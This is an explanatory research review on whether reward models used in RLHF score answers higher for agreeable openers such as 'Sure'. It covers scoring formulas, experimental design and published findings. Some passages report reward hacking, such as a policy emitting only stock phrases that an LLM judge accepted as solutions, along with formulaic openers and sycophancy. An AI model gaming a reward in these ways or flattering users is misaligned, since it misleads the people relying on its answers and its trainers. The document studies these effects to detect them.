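# Do reward models pay for compliant-sounding opening words?

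## How answers are scored, and what it means to pay for an opening word

A reward model is a neural network that takes in a prompt and a candidate answer and returns a single number rating the answer's quality. Developers train it on comparisons of answers, then use its scores to train a chatbot's underlying language model, called the policy. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Training pushes the policy towards answers that score well, so a flaw in the scoring can become a habit of the chatbot. Length, formatting and flattery are well-known features that can raise a score without improving the answer. Chatbots also often begin with "Sure", "Certainly" or "Of course", and one possible reason is that reward models give answers with these openings a higher score regardless of what follows.

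### From comparisons to a score

Training starts from pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a person marks the better answer in each pair. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* that these judgements often combine several aims, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, into one verdict, which crowdworkers reach by interpreting the developers' guidelines. The resulting data record which answer the person preferred, but not the reason.

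To turn verdicts into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out the idea: each item has a hidden positive strength, and observed preferences are a noisy reflection of those strengths. The chance that one answer beats another is its share of their combined strength. If we write each strength as e raised to the power r, so that r can be any number, the formula becomes

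p(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose a reward model gives answer A a score of 2.0 and answer B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that people will prefer A about 82% of the time. During training, the penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the answer the person chose, which is 0.20 if they chose A and 1.70 if they chose B. Training adjusts the network to reduce these penalties across the whole dataset, which widens the gap between winners and losers. The network can use any feature that helps tell winners from losers, including one that played no part in the person's decision.

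The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to both would leave the prediction at 82%, so a score of 2.0 is meaningful only when compared with another score.

In the next stage the policy writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) changes the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, give the usual objective, which is to maximise

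average r(x, a) − η · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where x is a prompt, a is an answer from the policy π, and π₀ is the language model as it stood before this stage. The KL term measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved away from those of π₀, and η sets the price of moving. The policy therefore gains most from changes that raise the score a good deal while keeping its writing close to what it was.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the preference pairs. The logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the trained policy to its probability under π₀ then acts as an implicit reward. Developers also use language models such as GPT-4 as judges to choose the better of two answers. These judges pick a winner without giving a score, so a bias toward some feature appears in how often answers with that feature win.

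### The opener bonus

An opener is the first few words of an answer, before any content. An agreeable opener is one that signals willingness, such as "Sure" or "Absolutely". Take an answer y to a prompt x, put an opener o in front of it, and leave every other word alone. The opener bonus is the average change in score over many prompts and answers:

bonus(o) = average of [r(x, o + y) − r(x, y)].

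This is a causal quantity because it measures how the score changes when someone changes only the opening. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) defines the effect of any attribute of an answer in the same way and calls it by its standard statistical name, the average treatment effect. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) calls essentially the same average the "bias strength". If "Sure," adds 0.5 to an answer's score, the model predicts, by the Bradley–Terry formula, that people will prefer the version with "Sure," to the otherwise identical version about 62% of the time.

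A positive bonus is not necessarily a fault, because people may like a friendly start. Wang and colleagues count an attribute as a bias only if the reward model scores answers higher for having it and a judge standing in for human opinion tends to prefer answers without it. The bonus can also be negative. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) tracks how the score changes over the course of an answer to "What is the capital of Italy?" The bare answer "Rome" finished with the highest score. With "It is Rome", the score fell during the uninformative opening, then rose sharply once the city's name appeared. This is only one prompt, and "It is" does not signal willingness, but the example shows that a reward model can lower the score for filler words.

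It would be easier to collect a large number of answers, split them by whether they begin with "Sure", and compare the average scores. The trouble is that answers beginning with "Sure" usually also do what the user asked. Imagine a reward model that ignores the opening entirely, gives 2 points to every answer that carries out the request and takes 1 point from every answer that does not. Applied to 100 answers, it might produce these averages:

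| Opening | Carry out the request | Do not | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" (50 answers) | 45 | 5 | 1.7 |
| Anything else (50 answers) | 20 | 30 | 0.2 |

The answers with "Sure" score 1.5 points higher, but the opener bonus is exactly zero because deleting the word from all fifty would not change any of their scores.

Reber and colleagues produced the same illusion with a real reward model. They took film reviews and added typing errors only to those that began with a vowel. There is no evident reason for a review's first letter to affect its score, so the true effect should be close to zero. But the comparison of averages showed a penalty for starting with a vowel, and the penalty grew as they added more errors. Wang and colleagues also describe a comparison of averages, made prompt by prompt, but set it aside for the more practical reason that answers with a given attribute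 may be too rare to sample.

Published examples of preferred answers can also differ in more than their opening words. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the effect of an affirmative opening with a request for five countries that start with S. The preferred answer begins "Sure, here are five countries" and the other begins "Here are 5 countries". But the first lists Syria and Serbia where the second lists South Africa and Sri Lanka. Attributing the preference to the opening word would require a minimal pair, two answers that differ only in that word. Such pairs are hard to build well because a language model that rewrites an answer tends to tidy up other parts of it too.

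The bonus also depends on which prompts and answers go into the average. Wang and colleagues found that lists made a mean difference of only 0.02 points to one leading reward model's scores over a broad mixture of prompts, but added 2.30 points when users asked how to do an everyday task. The bonus for an opener could vary in the same way. Reber and colleagues note that the effect of adding an attribute to answers that lack it can differ substantially from the effect of removing it from answers that have it. This is easy to see with openers, since "Sure," fits well in front of a recipe but makes no sense in front of "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that."

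### The word, compliance, agreement and confidence

Agreeable openers tend to appear with other features that reward models may score highly. Much of the confusion about "Sure" comes from treating evidence about one of these features as evidence about another.

The agreeable word is the narrowest of them. In the request for countries, one answer begins "Sure, here are five countries that start with S" and the other begins "Here are five countries that start with S". The answers are equally useful because they list the same five countries.

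Compliance means doing what the user asked, whatever words the answer begins with. In another of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a user wants sentences from outlets such as the Guardian or Forbes that contain a particular phrase. One answer supplies two sentences and names a source for each. The other begins "I'm sorry, but I cannot provide verbatim excerpts" and offers summaries. The first answer was preferred, though it has no agreeable opener. Zhang and colleagues present the pair as an example of a preference for links, so a single comparison can support several explanations. An answer can also open agreeably without complying. When asked for a handful of advertising keywords, two chatbots in the same collection begin "Sure, I can help" but then ask questions about the product instead of supplying any keywords.

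Agreement concerns the user's opinions. In one of Wang and colleagues' test prompts, a user declares that the moon rocks are fake and the landings were staged, then asks "am I right?" An answer agrees if it says yes rather than explaining where the rocks came from. Sycophancy is agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of accuracy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) compares the learned rewards for agreeing with the user and for correcting them, on prompts where the user has stated something false. It argues that if the people who label the data favour answers that affirm the user's view, the learned reward will favour agreement.

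The same word can belong to either category. "Absolutely" expresses willingness when a user asks for a recipe, but it is a false answer when a user who is wrong asks "am I right?" A test of the opener bonus that included many questions of the second kind would partly measure sycophancy.

Sounding confident is different from sounding willing. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) compared "The answer is …" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is …", keeping the answer the same. When the answer was wrong, all five of the reward models they tested significantly favoured the direct version, although the hedge was more honest. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out that this gives a policy an incentive to sound confident whether or not it has grounds for confidence. "Certainly" and "Absolutely" sound both willing and confident, so if a reward model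 scored answers higher for opening with either word, it would be unclear which quality raised the score. Comparing several openers would help to separate the two.

The term "prefix bias" can also cause confusion. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (Kumar, He and colleagues, 2025) introduces it as a shift in preferences caused by small changes to "query prefixes", which suggests words placed before the user's question. In the paper's experiments, however, the added words come before the answer and state an identity, such as "I am a woman." or "I am a man." One reward model, trained on legal-advice discussions from Reddit, preferred an answer beginning with "I am a woman." to the same answer without those words in 98.8% of cases. A few opening words can evidently dominate a score. But these words identify the speaker and express no willingness to help, so the result doesn't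 show whether opening with "Sure" raises the score.

### Why a bonus for a word would matter

Zhang and colleagues observe that changing an answer's format is usually easier than improving its content, which makes format an attractive route to a higher score. The same reasoning applies to a stock opening, which a policy can produce with almost no effort. The mildest consequence is tedium. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) includes formulaic openings among the faults it penalises in counselling conversations, such as "That's a really helpful way of putting it" when it adds nothing of clinical value. More seriously, a habit of starting with "Sure" might change which requests a model goes on to refuse. Neither consequence is certain. Wang and colleagues caution that a policy may never learn its reward model's bias if the favoured text is very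 unlike what the policy already writes, though this applies less to "Sure", which chatbots already write often.

Few tests isolate the opening word, and their results conflict, while the evidence that reward models favour compliance and agreement is much stronger. It is still unclear whether adding an agreeable opener, and nothing else, raises an answer's score, and in which reward models. If it does, reward models must learn this from something in the preference data, and the policy may or may not learn to use such openers. It is also unclear whether the opener changes what a model refuses, and how developers could remove the bonus without also lowering the score of answers that simply do what the user asked.

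## Measuring the reward for an opening phrase

The opener bonus is easy to calculate. Most mistakes come from choosing openers or prompts poorly, or from comparing responses that differ in more than their first words.

### Openers, controls and prompts

The test should cover several agreeable openers, such as "Sure,", "Certainly," and "Of course,", because a result for only one may reflect a quirk of that word. To help separate willingness from confidence, it should also include "Happy to help.", which expresses only willingness, and "Clearly,", which expresses only confidence.

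Neutral openers, such as "So," or "For reference,", add words without expressing willingness to comply. If "For reference," raises scores as much as "Certainly," does, willingness can't explain the increase. Neutral openers should also be about as common in English as the agreeable ones, because "Sure" is a very common word and reward models may score common words higher. Christian and colleagues scored single words as answers to three short questions, and on each question at least seven of their ten reward models gave significantly higher scores to more common words.

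Comparisons with a known result also help. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adapts a method by Kaplan that included one condition with no true effect and others with a known effect. For openers, comparing "So," with "Now," could serve as the no-effect condition, since it shows how far a trivial change of wording moves the score. The contrast between direct and hedged wrong answers that Fein and colleagues tested could serve as the known effect. A test that misses the preference for directness in the same models is unlikely to detect a small bonus for "Sure,".

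The prompts should come from four groups, because an agreeable opening means something different in each:

- Ordinary requests, such as a request for a recipe, where "Sure," fits naturally.
- Borderline but harmless requests, such as how to kill a frozen computer program, which a cautious model might wrongly refuse.
- Clearly improper requests, where the better answer may be to decline.
- Questions with a false premise, where "Absolutely" may endorse something untrue.

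XSTest, a published collection of prompts, covers the middle two groups. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) used its 250 safe prompts, which resemble unsafe requests, and its 200 unsafe ones. Wang and colleagues generated prompts on 20 topics, including everyday how-to guides, requests that look suspicious but are benign, help with common unethical behaviour, and questions from users who firmly believe a misconception. The topic labels are only a rough guide, so someone has to read and sort the prompts one by one. For example, the prompts on unethical behaviour include a question about whether public libraries offer free film streaming.

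### Building and scoring the pairs

The cleanest way to make a minimal pair is to insert a fixed phrase. The researcher removes any opener the answer already has and puts the new one in front. A simple program can confirm that the two versions are identical after the opening, except for a capital letter that may change after a comma. The opener's punctuation can also affect the score. Wang and colleagues note that an earlier study of formatting found a reward model that scored answers lower for exclamation marks, so a test of "Sure!" would partly measure the effect of the exclamation mark.

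An answer sometimes needs a small change to read naturally after the opener, so researchers ask a language model to rewrite it. Wang and colleagues told the rewriter to make minimal edits and keep the answer's approximate length, style and tone. In one experiment they also told it not to change whether the answer refused or complied, an instruction that would be essential in a test of openers. They used rewriters from three companies to reduce the chance that one model's tendencies produced the result.

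They then checked the rewritten answers in several ways. They measured how often the intended feature was present. When the rewriters had to begin answers with a set sentence about objective analysis, the share of answers that did so rose from 0.4% to 99.7%. They also showed a language model pairs of answers and asked it to guess what had changed. If, in a test of an opener, the model guessed that the second answer was friendlier throughout, that would suggest the pairs differed in more than the opener.

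Each answer should be scored as a complete reply in the chat format the reward model was trained on, including the markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* explains that standard training uses only the score at the final token, usually an end-of-text marker. (A token is a word or fragment of a word.) In seven reward models trained this way, the score at the end of the answer was higher for the better answer in 83.9% to 93.5% of pairs. The score halfway through was higher for the better answer in only 48% to 60% of pairs, which is close to guessing. Cutting answers short to save computing time, or leaving out the end marker, would therefore produce unreliable scores.

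### The bias-strength formula

Wang and colleagues' bias strength extends the opener bonus to any attribute A:

R(A) = average over prompts x of the average over pairs i of [r(x, yᵢ with A) − r(x, yᵢ without A)].

Because the formula averages within each prompt first, a prompt with ten pairs counts no more than a prompt with two.

A second quantity, J(A), comes from a judge that compares the two answers in each pair. The judge's verdict counts as 1 if it prefers the answer with A, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it prefers the other answer, and J(A) is the average. In these terms, their condition for calling A a bias is

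R(A) > 0 and J(A) < 0.5.

If a reward model gave "Sure," a bonus of 0.30 and the judge preferred the version with "Sure," in 55% of pairs, the bonus would not count as a bias under this definition.

The weak point in Wang and colleagues' method is the judge, a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.5) that may share the reward model's preferences. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) found that language-model judges chose the more sycophantic answer in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it in about 50%. For each attribute, the team collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs, took the majority verdict, and calculated how often a reward model's choice conflicted with it, which they call the miscalibration rate. A study of openers would benefit from the same check, because a language model and a person might well differ over something as small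 as a polite opening.

### Separating the word from the deed

Minimal pairs isolate the effect of the opener, but they don't show how it compares in size with the effect of compliance, or whether it depends on what the rest of the answer does. To measure both, a crossed design combines every type of opener with every type of body. The table shows this design for a request to name five countries, using invented scores.

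| Opener | Body complies | Body declines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | "Sure. Here are five countries …" (2.3) | "Sure. I can't help with that." (−2.6) |
| None | "Here are five countries …" (2.0) | "I can't help with that." (−2.0) |
| Apologetic | "I'm sorry. Here are five countries …" (1.2) | "I'm sorry. I can't help with that." (−1.8) |

Answers in the same column of the table differ only in their opener, and answers in the same row differ only in what they do. Natural answers fall mostly in the top left and bottom right cells, whose scores differ by 4.1 points. The crossed design splits this difference into a gain of 4.0 from complying, a gain of 0.3 from adding "Sure." to the complying answer, and a loss of 0.2 from dropping the apology.

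The mismatched answers provide information that natural answers can't. If a reward model responded to the word alone, "Sure." would get about the same bonus in both columns. In the invented scores, it adds 0.3 to the complying answer and subtracts 0.6 from the refusal, so the reward model is responding to how the opener fits the rest of the answer. The 0.6 drop could still combine a small bonus for the word with a larger penalty for contradiction. A positive bonus in both columns would be much stronger evidence that the word itself is rewarded.

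*Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) varied the body of the response in a similar way. It had five reward models score five ways of responding to a request, from complying to refusing, under three conditions. Pairing each opener with each way of responding would make this a crossed design.

Someone must also label each body as compliant or refusing, and many answers fall in between. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) provides a five-level scale for this. Level 1 is a direct answer, level 2 is a partial answer or a safe alternative, and levels 3 to 5 are increasingly severe refusals. The grader should see the body without its opener, since "I'm sorry" could make a helpful answer look like a refusal. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* gives its grader the whole response. That suits a study of what models end up saying, but in a crossed design the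 opener could influence the body's label.

Refusals are usually much shorter than helpful answers, so in comparisons across a row, part of the 4.0 points for compliance could come from length. Comparisons down a column avoid this problem because the body stays the same.

### A worked example

Suppose a researcher tests "Sure," on 200 ordinary prompts, with one pair of answers for each. The score differences have a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 1.2. All these numbers are invented.

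Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual calculation for paired data. The standard error is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of pairs:

1.2 / √200 ≈ 0.085.

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the mean, from about 0.13 to 0.47, so the bonus is probably positive, but its size is uncertain.

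A difference of 0.30 means the reward model predicts that people will prefer the version with "Sure," about 57% of the time, by the Bradley–Terry formula (σ(0.30) ≈ 0.574). The ends of the interval correspond to 53% and 61%. This conversion applies only to reward models trained with that formula.

The differences vary widely around the average. If they follow a bell curve, "Sure," lowered the score of about 40% of the answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues report the skew rate, which is the share of pairs in which the version with the added feature wins, and it would be 60% here. The skew rate counts a win by 0.01 the same as a win by 3, so it should accompany the mean difference.

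Pairing makes the test far more sensitive. Suppose the scores themselves have a standard deviation of 3, because some prompts and answers score much higher than others. If the researcher compared 200 answers beginning with "Sure," to 200 unrelated answers without it, the standard error would be 0.3. The interval would run from −0.29 to 0.89, so the researcher could not distinguish the same bonus from zero.

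The calculation assumes that the 200 pairs are independent. If they came from 40 prompts with five answers each, pairs that share a prompt would probably show similar differences. If those differences had a correlation of 0.5, Miller's formula for clustered data would widen the interval to between 0.01 and 0.59. The correction can be larger. On one reading-comprehension benchmark, Miller found that it tripled the standard error. Prompts that a language model generated from one scenario, as in Wang and colleagues' method, may need the same correction.

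Showing that an opener has no meaningful effect takes a lot of data. An interval of −0.15 to 0.19 includes zero, but also bonuses that might matter. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses equivalence tests, in which researchers decide in advance how small an effect must be to count as negligible. If the limit were 0.1 points, the whole interval would have to lie between −0.1 and 0.1. With a standard deviation of 1.2, that would take at least 550 independent pairs, even if the measured bonus were exactly zero.

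### Comparing the bonus with the spread of rewards

Whether 0.30 is a large bonus depends on the reward model's scale. Christian and colleagues found that the variance of scores across possible one-token answers to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" ranged from less than 0.001 in one reward model to about 12 in another. A difference of 0.30 would be more than nine standard deviations in the first model and less than a tenth of one in the second.

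The most useful benchmark for an opening phrase's bonus is the spread of scores among the policy's own answers to one prompt, since those are the answers compared during training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) calls the variance of these scores the reward variance. Doubling every reward would quadruple the variance without changing which answer the model prefers, so the researcher should divide the bonus by the standard deviation, which would double along with the bonus.

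Suppose the policy writes 16 answers to each prompt, and their scores typically have a standard deviation of 1.5. A bonus of 0.30 is then 0.2 standard deviations, which would lift a median answer to about the 58th percentile. If the standard deviation were 0.4, the same bonus would lift it to about the 77th percentile, and opening with "Sure," would often determine which answer scored highest.

*Let Them Down Easy!* standardises scores within each reward model so that different models can be compared. But a standard deviation calculated over all prompts also includes differences between easy and difficult prompts. This can make the bonus for an opening phrase look small even when it is large compared with the differences among answers to the same prompt.

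Another way to judge the size of the effect is to add the opener to only the worse of two answers and check whether the reward model then scores it higher. Kumar and colleagues did this with statements of identity. Their reward model for legal advice agreed with human preferences about 79% of the time, but its accuracy fell by 18 percentage points when they added "I am a woman." to the worse answer. The same procedure would work with "Sure,".

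### How the test goes wrong

An opener makes the answer longer. "Sure," adds very little, but "Absolutely! I'd be happy to help you with that." adds nine words, a large change to a one-sentence reply. Fein and colleagues found length biases in all five of their reward models, but in different directions. An older model scored wordy answers higher, while several newer ones scored them lower. Length could therefore create a false bonus for an opener or hide a real one. A bonus that grows or shrinks with the number of added words, whatever those words are, is a sign of length bias. Comparing each agreeable opener with a neutral opener of the same length removes most of the problem.

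Comparing natural answers that endorse the user with those that don't would also partly compare short answers with long ones. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that the endorsing answers were about 125 characters shorter, after adjusting for which model wrote them.

A model asked to rewrite only the opening of a text may change other parts too. Reber and colleagues asked GPT-4o only to change whether misspelled film reviews began with a vowel, but it also corrected the spelling. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6 because of the spelling, but someone who simply compared the scores before and after would attribute the rise to the first letter.

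They rewrite the answer a second time to restore the original attribute, then compare the two rewritten versions. In the example, the second rewrite also scored −5.6, so the apparent effect vanished. The method assumes that unwanted edits don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of the attribute. Both assumptions could fail for openers. A model told to begin with "Certainly" may make the whole answer warmer, and a model told to remove the word may make the whole answer cooler. The two rewrites would then still differ in warmth as well as in the opener.

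In an example from Bharadwaj and colleagues, a neutral answer about exercise says that research supports its health benefits. The sycophantic version begins "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" and later praises the user's "insightful question". This pair is reasonable for studying flattery, but it couldn't show whether the first few words affected the score, because the answers also differ after the opening.

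An inserted opener can also make the text unnatural. Kumar and colleagues found that reward models trained on Reddit discussions preferred answers with a statement of gender, while reward models trained on machine-written answers from the AI company Anthropic preferred answers without one. The researchers suggest that a statement such as "I am a man" looks out of place in a machine-written answer.

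"Sure," could look out of place before a block of code or an answer that starts "Great question!" If every opener lowers the score, including the neutral ones, the reward model may just be penalising awkward text. Comparing one opener with another, as Kumar and colleagues also did, helps because both versions contain an insertion, but it doesn't help if one opener fits the answer better than the other.

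Pooling the prompts can hide opposite effects. If "Sure," adds 0.6 points on 100 ordinary prompts and subtracts 0.6 on 100 improper ones, the overall average is zero. With enough prompts, the interval around zero will be narrow, which looks like good evidence that the opener has no effect. A plot of the individual differences would show two clusters. It is safer to report the four groups separately from the start and to give an overall figure only alongside them.

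Finally, researchers may test many openers and report only the most striking result. Twenty openers and four groups of prompts make 80 comparisons, and if no opener had any effect, about four would still pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no true effect. Wang and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. The p-value in the worked example is about 0.0005, and correcting for 80 tests would raise it to about 0.04, just below the 5% threshold.

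The software library *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), which compares evaluation results, offers a less severe correction called Holm's method. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one less than that, and so on. Chandrahas stresses that the number of tests must include every comparison a researcher made, even those left out of the final paper. Another safeguard, used in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, is to choose promising openers on one set of prompts and test them on another.

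### What a one-word answer can tell

A much simpler method would be to have the reward model score the single word "Sure" as an answer. Christian and colleagues scored every token in each reward model's vocabulary, about 128,000 or 256,000 depending on the model, as a reply to questions that asked for one word.

The method needs no rewriter, covers every possible word, and has no response body to confuse the result. It can reveal that a reward model gives higher scores to common words, or low scores to words for particular groups of people. The scores also depend heavily on the question. Words with positive meanings tended to score higher as answers to "What, in one word, is the best thing ever?", while negative words tended to score higher when the question asked for the worst thing.

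Scoring "Sure" as a complete answer can't measure the opener bonus. "Sure" makes no sense as an answer to "What is the greatest thing ever?", so a low score wouldn't show how much the word adds at the start of a good answer. It is a sensible reply to "Can you help me?", but there it also expresses agreement, and a high score could reflect that.

Reading the reward model's score just after "Sure" in a full answer doesn't isolate the reward for that word either. In an ordinary reward model, the score at that point is mostly noise. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* describes a way to train reward models so that the score partway through an answer predicts the final score. In such a model, a high score after "Sure" might mean only that answers with this opening usually do what the user asked.

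## What tests of reward models have found

No published study appears to have measured how much an opener such as "Sure" or "Certainly" changes a current reward model's score. Researchers have instead tested openings that sound certain or doubtful, openings with no answer after them, single words, and answers that agree with the user. These experiments limit the plausible size of the effect, but they don't settle whether an agreeable opener raises the score, lowers it or leaves it unchanged.

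### Hints from trained models and benchmarks

The writing of trained policies gives a weak hint about which openings reward models favor. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) used GPT-4o to look for formulaic writing in the policies trained for the study. GPT-4o found "Certainly" openings in policies built on Llama, Meta's family of language models. In the smallest policy built on Qwen, Alibaba's family, nearly every answer began with "Unfortunately", followed by "I must inform you" or "I must disclose". The paper suggests that this template earned high rewards whatever the content. A general reward for agreeable openers would not easily explain the "Unfortunately" openings. The paper reports no test that removed either word and rescored the answers, so the habits could also come from the language models' earlier training.

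Opening words can also predict the labels in a benchmark. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a program that searches labelled data for surface features that predict the label, and applies it to RewardBench 2, a benchmark of preferred and rejected answers. In the safety subset, apologetic refusals were the strongest sign of the preferred answer. The odds of an answer being preferred were 161 times as high with this wording as without it. This is unsurprising, since declining is usually the right response to a harmful request and chatbots usually apologise when they decline. The analysis examined only the benchmark's labels and didn't test a reward model. But a reward model could do well on such questions by favouring apologies alone, so a high benchmark score doesn't prove that it ignores opening words.

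### Openings that sound certain or doubtful

The closest experiment tested phrases that express certainty or doubt. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) collected such phrases from chatbots and turned 30 common ones into templates for answering questions such as "What is the capital of Mauritania?" A reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source project, then scored 183 question–answer pairs in these phrasings.

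| Phrasing | Illustration | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | "It's Nouakchott." | 4.03 |
| Certain | "I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott." | 0.82 |
| Doubtful | "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott." | −1.86 |

The reward model scored expressions of doubt 5.89 points below plain statements, but it also scored expressions of certainty 3.21 points below them. If these scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 3.21 predicts that people will choose the plain version about 96% of the time. Zhou and colleagues found a much milder preference in the model's training data, where annotators chose plain text only 9% more often than text with expressions of certainty. The comparison is rough because the answers in the datasets also differed in other ways, but the reward model seems to have exaggerated a slight human preference.

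Length probably doesn't explain the penalty. The same older model gave higher scores to wordy maths solutions in the tests by Fein and colleagues, so the extra words in "I'm 100% certain" should have raised the score, if anything. A better explanation may be that a plain statement already sounds confident. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people only the beginning of an answer and asked whether they would rely on it or look the answer up. The participants relied on plain openings nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on openings that declared certainty, so "I'm certain" added little to what they already assumed. That could explain why declaring certainty doesn't raise the score, but not why it lowers it by three points.

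The result is weak evidence against a large bonus for "Certainly", because "I'm certain it's Nouakchott" is a claim about a fact, whereas "Certainly, here is a recipe" expresses willingness. The answers were also so short that the added phrase made up most of the text. The experiment didn't include a neutral opener such as "For reference," so any preamble might have lowered the score. The reward model is also dated. Fein and colleagues measured its accuracy on RewardBench 2 at 26.4%, compared with 69.8% to 89.4% for the four newer models they tested.

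Those four models provide the best evidence that opening words still matter. Three belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, which share a training procedure but start from different language models, and the fourth comes from the Allen Institute for AI. Fein and colleagues gave all five models questions from four benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge. They put either "The answer is" or "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before the same answer. They argued that a reward model capable of the task should rank direct correct answers highest, followed by hedged correct answers, hedged wrong answers, and direct wrong answers.

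None of the models followed this order reliably. The researchers measured how often each model scored a correct answer above a wrong one, then repeated the comparison with the hedge added only to the correct answer. Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for the OpenAssistant model, whose accuracy was already low, to 30.6 points for the smallest Skywork model. Skywork-Llama-8B ranked first on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time, but on multiple-choice maths questions it scored a hedged correct answer above a direct wrong one only 26.5% of the time. Some of these errors would have occurred without the hedge, but adding it lowered the model's accuracy by an average of 27.1 points across the four benchmarks.

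On those maths questions, the four newer models scored the direct version of the correct answer above the hedged version more than 99% of the time. The rate was just as high on questions where the reward model had otherwise ranked a wrong answer first, so the penalty for hedging did not depend on whether the model could solve the problem. The penalty varied with the type of question, however, and on PlausibleQA, a set of questions with believable wrong answers, the Allen Institute's model favoured the hedged version of a wrong answer in 62.6% of cases.

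The experiment shows that a fixed opening phrase can reverse a ranking while the answer stays the same. It doesn't test agreeable openers, because a hedge like "I'm not entirely sure" indicates how far to trust the answer, while "Sure," in front of a recipe adds no information about the recipe. A penalty for doubt also doesn't imply a reward for certainty, since the OpenAssistant model scored both below a plain statement.

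Some of the penalty may also come from the added length. The hedge puts seven extra words before an answer that may be only one word long, and the newer models gave lower scores to wordy maths solutions. Testing a neutral seven-word phrase would have shown how much of the drop came from doubt. The capital-of-Italy example in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* suggests that extra words can lower a score wherever they appear. "It is Rome" scored lower than "Rome", and so did "Rome, also known as The Eternal City", where the extra words are true and come after the answer.

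### Openings with no answer after them

In at least one training run, an opening phrase earned reward by itself, though from a different kind of scorer. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied language models that are given a question and a reference answer and judge whether a policy's answer matches the reference. The policy gets a reward of 1 for a "yes" and 0 for a "no". In one experiment, the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. It had stopped solving the problems and produced only stock phrases that announce a solution, which the judge kept marking correct.

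The researchers then gave a range of judges ten content-free answers to problems from five reasoning sets, all of which a judge should reject. Some of the answers were phrases that normally introduce reasoning, and others were only a punctuation mark or a blank space. One judge specially trained for the task wrongly accepted about 1% on average, while Llama 3 70B accepted about 81%. The leading commercial models of the time fell in between, with averages of 6% for OpenAI's o1, 12% for Anthropic's Claude 4 and 15% for GPT-4o. Within one family of Qwen models, the mid-sized ones made few of these errors and judged well, but the error rate rose again in the largest.

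The punctuation marks and blank spaces help show whether the judges were responding to the words. Llama 3 70B accepted a blank space more than three-quarters of the time on every set of problems, so its errors had little to do with wording. It seems to have handled near-empty answers badly. GPT-4o, by contrast, accepted a promise to solve the problem step by step more often than any of the symbols on all five sets, so the phrase itself appears to have had some effect.

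To train judges not to accept an introduction as an answer, Zhao and colleagues generated 20,000 worked solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these fragments as wrong, and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The two judges trained on this mixture accepted fewer than 1% of the content-free answers on average, although none of the test phrases had appeared in the added data. The smaller judge's verdicts still matched human verdicts as closely as GPT-4o's did. Removing the question from the judge's instructions also sharply reduced errors on maths problems, but judges often need the question for other kinds of reasoning.

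These results give reason to be wary of openings in general, but they don't measure whether an opening raises the score of a full answer, because the phrase replaced the answer instead of introducing it. A judge might accept an introduction with nothing after it and still give no extra credit to the same introduction before a full solution. The judges also marked answers only right or wrong, so a phrase could not raise the score of an answer already marked right.

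Adding approved vocabulary to full answers can have almost no effect on their scores. *TherapyGym* (2026) inserted terms from cognitive behavioural therapy into two or three of the therapist's turns in each of 320 therapy conversations, without trying to improve the therapy. The average number of such terms rose from 1.87 to 6.38 per conversation, but the quality score from a judge built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell slightly, from 0.2317 to 0.2282. A version with longer, smoother turns but no added terms scored 0.2271. The terms were not openers, but the experiment shows that a scorer doesn't necessarily reward words just because they tend to appear in good answers.

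### Single words as whole answers

The one-word test by Christian and colleagues can't measure an opener bonus, but it shows how differently their ten reward models treat individual words.

Two of the models came from the same developer and were similar in size, but one was built on Google's Gemma 2 and the other on Llama 3.2. For the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the Gemma model scored words such as "love", "wonder" and "hope" highest. The Llama model put "freedom" first and also ranked "opportunity" and "discovery" highly. Their lowest-scoring answers differed even more. The Gemma model's were mainly slurs and words for violence, while the Llama model's were mainly fragments of computer code.

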